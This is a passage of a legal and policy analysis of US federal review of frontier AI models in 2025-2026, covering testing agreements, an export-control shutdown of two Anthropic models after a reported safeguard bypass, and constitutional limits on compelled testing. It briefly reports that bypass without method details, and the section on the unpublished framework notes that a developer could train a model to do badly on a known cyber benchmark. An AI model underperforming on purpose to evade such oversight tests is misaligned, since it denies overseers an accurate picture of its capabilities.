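Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a commission that advises Congress that CFIUS was working well overall. But she wanted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to act as a check on "mission creep", the gradual spread of the committee's work into other areas. She also proposed that Congress pass general data privacy laws, so that the committee would not have to deal with the problem one foreign buyer at a time. Finally, she wanted the committee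 to report how often its agreements affect investors from allied countries. These ideas are sensible, and none would require the government to reveal secrets. But government lawyers would struggle to stop a president who wanted a particular term, and companies would still have strong reasons to sign.

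## Federal review of frontier AI models since 2023

Congress has not required developers to submit AI models for testing, so since 2023 officials have used powers granted by other laws or relied on companies to cooperate. CFIUS, by contrast, has statutory authority to impose conditions on a foreign buyer.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which also contains CFIUS's powers. The order required developers to notify the government before training a model with a very large amount of computing power. They also had to give the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out how people could misuse it. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Biden's order did not encourage developers to hand over the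 models themselves.

The order's trigger was easy to apply because developers know how much computing power they plan to use. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do, and officials had to rely on tests that developers ran on their own products. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

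### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI, the NIST unit that does the testing, has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These also cover joint research and tests on models already in use.

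By that month, CAISI had conducted more than 40 evaluations, for which it often received model versions with fewer safeguards. Evaluators can use those versions to test what a model can do, but they need the version customers will use to test how hard the safeguards are to get past.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. No federal law requires a company to sign such an agreement.

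### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen organisations use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models and planned for the President to sign it in May.

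The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the President that morning and passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to Just Security, it cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause stating that it created no mandate.

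Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

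The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. Because the test is secret, a developer cannot be sure whether its model is covered without asking. Inventors have the same problem with the classified list that patent screeners use, although the order at least gives developers someone to ask.

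Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary, describes three options for developers under the framework. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

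The licensing clause states that nothing in its section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so the Commerce Department keeps the powers it already had under export law.

The Congressional Research Service saw several possible weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Developers that took part could face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. A federal collection of such details would attract spies and criminals.

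The government also wants to use these models. On 5 June Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. Some of the officials who judge whether a model is dangerous therefore work for agencies that want to use it.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release.

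Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of those safeguards. Officials learned of the report and spoke to Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Sacks's and Anthropic's accounts. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official had told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

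On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence, without issuing a general rule. Just Security notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China. No administration had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

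The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, which would have put the deadline at about 6:50 p.m.

Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and had no reliable way to check them quickly. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered people in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship, so it might be able to obey a similar order more selectively in future.

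Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. The company said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow way around the safeguards justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that cannot be bypassed.

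The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quoted an official who confirmed that Commerce had sent it, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The text did not settle what legal authority Commerce had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter restricted people from every foreign country and identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which seems a closer fit.

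It is less clear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model and reads the reply. Like the rule that worried cryptographers in the 1970s, the "deemed export" rule covers releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But a user of Fable never sees the model weights or the source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing, in which customers run software on someone else's machines, as a service outside its rules. It has also said that potential access to a technology is not, alone, a release.

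Commerce might answer that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay questions the argument because someone can also, with much effort, work out source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs.

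Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought it had a plausible case if it treated certain answers, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools, as controlled technology. The justification for banning all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards could be trusted to block those answers. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered such access.

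Weights would have been easier to control, since they are the technology itself. The Biden administration had briefly put them on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. A control on weights would not have applied to Fable's ordinary users, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

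Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew exactly who was using it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide after 19 days.

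Anthropic had trained a new filter in the meantime. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked closely with the government on the training, and the filter blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often when people are writing or debugging ordinary programs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

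The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In its published list of commitments, Anthropic promises government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promises to assign staff to work alongside the testers, supply computing power for government research, and tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. CFIUS might put similar terms in a mitigation agreement, but Anthropic's list contains no deadlines or penalties.

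Outsiders still cannot fully judge how serious the problem was. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. When the company tested other models, including several of its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, many could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the most worrying result in the report. If those results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Software companies made the same argument about foreign availability in the 1990s, but Anthropic had tested the competing products itself rather than relying on their marketing material.

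The public evidence favors Anthropic in this argument, since the government has not released any tests of its own. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. But most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, including its report that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also did not respond, in either of its statements, to the claim that it refused to fix or withdraw the model when officials first asked.

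The two sides also had no common standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it. The government could still have acted in June under such a standard, but officials would have had to say which score they disputed.

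### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of to everyone, as it had planned. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand and had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

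According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that such an arrangement should not be the "long-term default". But OpenAI considered cooperation the best way to a wider release.

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the first customers. RANE says the federal government had vetted them, and the business news site PYMNTS says the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

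The GPT-5.6 case may be a better guide than the Anthropic case to what other developers can expect. Two weeks after shutting down a competitor's best models, officials made a request to OpenAI, and the company agreed. The officials issued no public letter and cited no regulation, and there was no decision that OpenAI or anyone else could appeal.

### The unpublished framework

All this happened before the procedure promised in the executive order existed. The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August but has described it only in general terms. It has not said which companies take part, what capabilities a model must have to be covered, or what happens if a developer and the reviewers disagree.

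Five Democratic senators wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and other officials on 3 August. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the senators asked what standards are used to decide whether a model is a security risk that warrants restrictions, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies.

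*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the lawsuit, describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If that is right, a developer could stay outside the framework by publishing its model, much as a company can avoid encryption review by publishing its source code. Allen also writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The available evidence does not show that the framework does this, because nobody outside the process has been able to read it and the known interventions, against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both came before it was finished.

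Secrecy about test questions and thresholds is easy to defend. A developer that knew the questions in a cyber benchmark could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold which abilities worry American officials. Secrecy about how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object is much harder to defend. BIS publishes all of this information for encryption, and the NSA receives those filings too.

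### Voluntary testing or licensing

The administration presents its approach as cooperation. When Trump signed the order in June, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a statement to *The New York Times*, quoted by IAPP. In September, Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

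The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice. In its view, the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The center warns that a president could use this power to favour allies, and gives the hypothetical example of letting one political party's committee, but not the other's, have a new model before an election.

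*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, repeated the licensing argument. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are one person's view. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime on 26 June. Others emphasized the lack of rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "almost vibes-based system", and Axios wrote of a "shadow AI policy" that operates case by case.

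Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Sacks, who defends the administration. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, the company refused, and the government then used a legal power that made the model unavailable to everyone. A developer that receives a similar request now has to expect the same if it refuses. Such a request meets the test for compelled review, because the company cannot refuse without losing something it needs.

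The evidence of compulsion is weaker for the testing itself. Nobody has reported that the government punished a developer for declining to submit a model. Anthropic had let officials examine Fable 5 before releasing it, but this did not protect the company. That might make testing look less worthwhile to other developers, although few would want to risk refusing.

Anthropic may also have been a special case. It was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being labeled a "supply chain risk", a decision that followed the company's attempt to limit how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities. If the feud influenced the decision to impose the controls, the episode is less useful for predicting how officials will treat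 other companies. That influence would also be a strong reason to want written rules.

On that point the companies are closer to the critics than to the White House. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the letter arrived, calling for outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Bills in Congress would create a compulsory process, but none has passed.

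### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not a signatory.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board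 committee that reviews compliance by then.

These promises cover how companies supervise themselves and give officials no new access to models. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. CFIUS also relies on auditors that companies pay for, but the government approves the candidates and can fine a company that breaks its agreement. The list of December and January commitments mentions neither government approval of auditors nor fines.

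The pledges were still voluntary on 6 December, when Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

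## Constitutional limits on compelled testing

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued to stop the federal government from testing its models. The known lawsuits concern related disputes. Legion, a customer of Anthropic, sued over the June export controls, and Protect Democracy sued to see the unpublished framework. Elon Musk's company xAI is fighting a California law on training data. A developer forced to submit a model could argue that the rule restrained its speech, took its property, subjected its business to an unlawful search or had no basis in any statute.

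In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine in detail a scheme in which developers would need a licence to train or release powerful language models. They conclude that it could survive a free speech challenge if it had the right procedures, but that Congress would have to authorise it. Mark and Scher favour such controls. A summary published as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) by the institute that supervised the work calls the paper a starting point rather than the final word. The paper does not cover property or searches.

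### Whether a model is speech

The code that engineers write to train and run a model has the best claim to First Amendment protection. Appeals courts treated source code as speech in Bernstein's and Junger's cases, although only the Junger ruling still stands. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write in readable text and discuss with each other.

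Weights are different because no person writes them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, adds that nobody can read them. The Supreme Court protects conduct as expression when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, and distributing a list of a trillion numbers meets neither condition.

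Developers have two replies. First, another essay in Lawfare argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because they are models of expressive activity and are built from it. Second, *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show users as editorial judgement. Barthold argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse to do.

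*Moody* is probably the companies' best authority, but it fits some parts of a model better than others. A developer's rule that its model should not insult people looks like an editorial choice, but officials want to test abilities that do not, such as breaking into a power company's network. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wrote in her *Moody* concurrence that the First Amendment analysis might change if a company left editorial choices to an AI system.

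A model's output has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do, because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda by mail, although its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, treating it as an extension of the users' own speech.

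Even if a court held that a model is speech, the government could still regulate it. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what something does, and the export rules passed that fairly easy test in Karn's case. If the rule is aimed at a message, they apply strict scrutiny, and the government has to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A test of hacking ability should get the easier standard, while a test for political bias would almost certainly get the harder one. Tests for weapons expertise fall somewhere between, because they single out answers by their subject.

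Mark and Scher think the government could meet even the harder standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes.

That precedent may not extend to AI models, because the ban covered help given to named groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. A developer that releases a model to the public is not working with anyone in particular. The TikTok ruling is a better precedent for the government, because the Court applied roughly the intermediate test and upheld a law much harsher than a testing requirement on national security grounds.

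Publishing weights for anyone to download raises harder constitutional questions than selling access to a model. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible advice, since the protections would burden the government much less than losing the whole system in court.

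### The safeguards a licensing scheme needs

If a model counts as speech, requiring permission to release it is a prior restraint, even if officials nearly always grant that permission. Courts allow such schemes only with safeguards, and Mark and Scher list four.

Officials need clear standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit because the city could refuse one on grounds as loose as "decency" or "convenience". The other three requirements are a quick decision, prompt access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The *Bernstein* judges took these from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case.

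In a 1971 case about obscene pictures that customs officers had seized, the Supreme Court set these deadlines at 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 days for the court to decide. The 21 days of testing in the Senate bill and the 30 days in the executive order are therefore not unusually long, but neither text sets a deadline for a judge to decide.

The safeguards matter much more if officials can block a release than if they can only test the model.

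| Safeguard | If officials can block a release | If officials can only test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Published grounds for refusal | A clear definition of which models developers must submit |
| Short deadline | The developer may release if officials miss it | The developer may release on a fixed day, whatever the result |
| Prompt judicial review | A judge rules on the refusal within weeks | A judge can hear disputes about coverage and fines |
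| Burden on the government | Officials prove that the release would be dangerous | Officials prove only that the law covers the model |

The Senate bill belongs in the right-hand column, because a developer could ignore the NSA's advice once the 21 days were over. The bill would still delay the release, but a court would probably accept a short delay that applied to every covered model, regardless of its output.

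A rule that gives officials no formal power to block a release can still work as a restraint if they have other ways to punish a developer. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court found this to be an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though the commission called it advice. A developer could make the same argument if testers advised it to hold back a model and it had reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

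That letter had none of the four safeguards. It did not explain the danger in detail, set a date for a final decision, offer a hearing or require the government to prove anything. The framework finished in August may be better, but as Conner notes, it is still unpublished. It is unlikely to count as a clear standard while developers cannot read it.

The government might answer that it does not need all these safeguards. Mark and Scher write that the safeguards are unnecessary if a scheme does not depend on the content of speech, citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings. This slightly overstates the decision, which excused the park district from the film censorship rules but still required standards clear enough for a judge to apply.

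An order that banned a release outright would face the toughest constitutional test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The government's best precedent is a 1979 order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But a single trial judge issued that order, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

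Mark and Scher doubt that a court would accept predictions about AI as proof of such harm. A completed test could provide better evidence. If evaluators had watched a model design a working attack on a water system, the government would no longer rely on speculation about what such models might do.

### Weights as property

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why AI developers may rely on this rule more than other companies. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack, and patent law excludes abstract ideas. Developers therefore protect weights mainly as trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, defines a trade secret as information that a company has kept secret and that gives it an advantage because competitors don't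 have it. Trade secret protection ends once the information becomes public.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before it could sell pesticides. It objected to the agency publishing the data or using them to approve competitors' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets were property, which helps developers, but it made the right to payment depend on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data.

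Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for certain data, so using or disclosing those data might be a taking. The Supreme Court found no taking for data submitted outside that period, because Monsanto had no good reason to expect secrecy. The Court said that when a company knows the terms and submits data in exchange for a registration, the result "can hardly be called a taking".

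The same reasoning could support a testing law. Developers would know the terms in advance and submit the model in return for permission to release it. Testers who examined the weights, kept them secret and deleted their copy afterwards would also leave the developer with everything it had before. On these facts, the government should win fairly easily.

Developers could answer that selling their own product is not a favour from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials demanded part of a raisin crop and compared this to the pesticide rule. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because it considered permission to sell dangerous chemicals a valuable government benefit, unlike the freedom to sell raisins. A court would have to decide which of these the sale of a frontier model more closely resembles, and the test results might influence its decision.

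A disagreement in *Monsanto* could help developers. The majority thought that a company in a long-regulated industry should expect the government to disclose its secrets one day. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a separate opinion that she was "frankly puzzled" by this view. Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so developers have a stronger reason than Monsanto did to expect secrecy.

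The government's position would be weakest if it did more than test. For example, the NSA might keep a copy of the weights and use the model to look for flaws in foreign software, a use that the developer would normally charge for and that a safety review does not require. Publishing the weights would be even harder to defend, because it would destroy the trade secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, although the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

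Courts rarely stop a federal programme because of a takings claim, since the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. In *Monsanto*, the Court also accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first. Musser recommends that AI laws include a similar system, since the Massachusetts law failed partly because it had no way to compensate the companies.

Patent law is more generous, at least in its text, because section 183 covers damage caused by a secrecy order itself, whereas *Monsanto* offers nothing for delay alone. A developer that lost sales during a review would have to meet a general test that weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and a few weeks' delay would probably not be enough. However, the developer would find it easier than most inventors to prove its losses, because it already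 has customers and prices.

xAI's lawsuit shows how specific a developer has to be. California requires AI companies to publish a general description of their training data, and xAI called this an uncompensated taking. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general and abstract. xAI has appealed. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would have no trouble identifying the secret.

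### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. Regulatory inspectors usually need the owner's consent or a warrant, though they can get a warrant without evidence of a crime.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a city law that required hotels to record their guests' details and show the records to any police officer on demand. Hotelkeepers who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The majority held the law unconstitutional because it gave hotelkeepers no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment.

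The city could fix this without losing much. An officer could serve a subpoena for the records, and the few hotelkeepers who objected could challenge it before an administrative judge. If the officer suspected someone would alter the register in the meantime, he could guard it until the judge ruled.

The government's best argument relies on an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspections without a warrant. The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing about running one posed a clear and significant risk to the public. Officials could argue that a model able to attack hospitals does pose such a risk.

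Developers could reply that danger alone does not make an industry closely regulated. The Court described the exception for such industries as narrow, and Congress has never passed a detailed set of rules for frontier models. Even in a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit their timing and scope so that owners know what to expect. An order to open all of a company's servers whenever officials asked would probably not meet these requirements.

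A testing law could avoid this dispute by giving the developer several days to object before an administrative judge. Police may want to surprise a hotel, but a developer knows its release date weeks ahead, so officials would lose little by waiting. They could require the developer to preserve an exact copy of the model during that time so that it can't substitute a weaker version. The Ralls ruling suggests that the developer should also see the unclassified evidence if officials then restrict a model it already owns.

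The government also does not need a warrant when a company consents to a search. Companies that sign CFIUS agreements often agree to site visits, and developers that work with CAISI agree to its tests. But consent given under a threat is easier to challenge, so officials who rely on voluntary cooperation have another reason not to punish developers that decline.

### What existing statutes allow

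A testing rule is invalid if no statute authorises it, even if its procedures are good. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing.

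The Defense Production Act gives officials their best basis for demanding information. Section 705 lets the President obtain it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Critics of Biden's 2023 order said the Act was about production, not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues considered that argument legally dubious. Section 705 also mentions inspecting a company's property, so officials might argue that it covers a test of the model itself. The section does not mention holding back a product, and Mark and Scher think using the Act to restrict releases would carry too much legal risk. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years, so it is an uncertain basis for a permanent programme.

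Export law gives officials more power over a release, but only where they can identify an export. The Commerce Department could in theory make testing a condition of a licence for foreign users, and few developers would refuse if it meant losing all their customers abroad. But it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Judges still give some weight to an agency's interpretation of a law if it has been thorough and consistent. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, so an interpretation that covered remote use would carry less weight.

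A company would still find it hard to bring that argument to court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the general law on challenging agency decisions, on which *Loper Bright* was based. The company would have to argue that officials had acted entirely outside their powers or had violated the Constitution. This helps explain why the June letter's weak legal basis did not make it less effective.

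The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict many transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A model that a San Francisco company has built for American customers does not easily fit that requirement, though foreign hackers who might use it are a threat from abroad. The Act also protects trade in informational materials, and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

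In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that this same Act did not allow the President to impose tariffs. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) thinks the ruling may limit presidential power well beyond trade, but describes the Court as fractured and the doctrine's future as unsettled.

The government's best answer comes from the dissenters. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, they concluded that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually gives presidents more freedom. Officials could argue that keeping cyberweapons from foreign enemies is a matter of foreign affairs. This argument is stronger for an export condition than for a rule about releases to Americans, and it has not yet won a majority, even in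 a case about imports.

The June 2026 executive order cites no statute and avoids these problems by asking developers to cooperate. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published six days later, predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory version with no arguable legal basis. But it explains that large developers might cooperate without being compelled, because they would help design the rules and choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, which could protect them from smaller competitors. On this view, a voluntary system may be harder to challenge than a compulsory one, because the companies best able to sue have reasons to support it.

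Existing law therefore gives officials a fair case for demanding information, a weaker one for demanding a test and a poor one for blocking a domestic release. Congress could grant the missing authority, but the agency it chose would have to justify its rules with evidence and normally invite public comment. Mark and Scher worry that models would change faster than the agency could finish this process. Rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from the comment requirement, so a testing programme based on security might move faster than one based on consumer safety, but give outsiders less chance to point out mistakes.

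## Which features of the older regimes fit frontier AI testing

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would supply the missing authority. The bills differ on who should examine a model, how deeply, and what should happen when the examiners find something dangerous.

### The bills before Congress

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would give the NSA a model's weights 21 days before release. It sets no numerical threshold for which models it covers, and would instead create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to determine which abilities pose a serious enough risk. NIST, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce and Treasury secretaries would choose members, and Commerce would add outside experts, including some from AI companies.

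Under the bill's penalty clause, a developer that skips the NSA's review owes at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the agency's "voluntary security guidance". The developer doesn't have to follow the guidance, but the fine continues until the NSA issues it, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to do so.

Before enforcing the rule, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If complying ends the case, as the clause seems to intend, a developer could sell an untested model until the notice came and then avoid the fine. A developer that had published its weights could not comply, because nobody can withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

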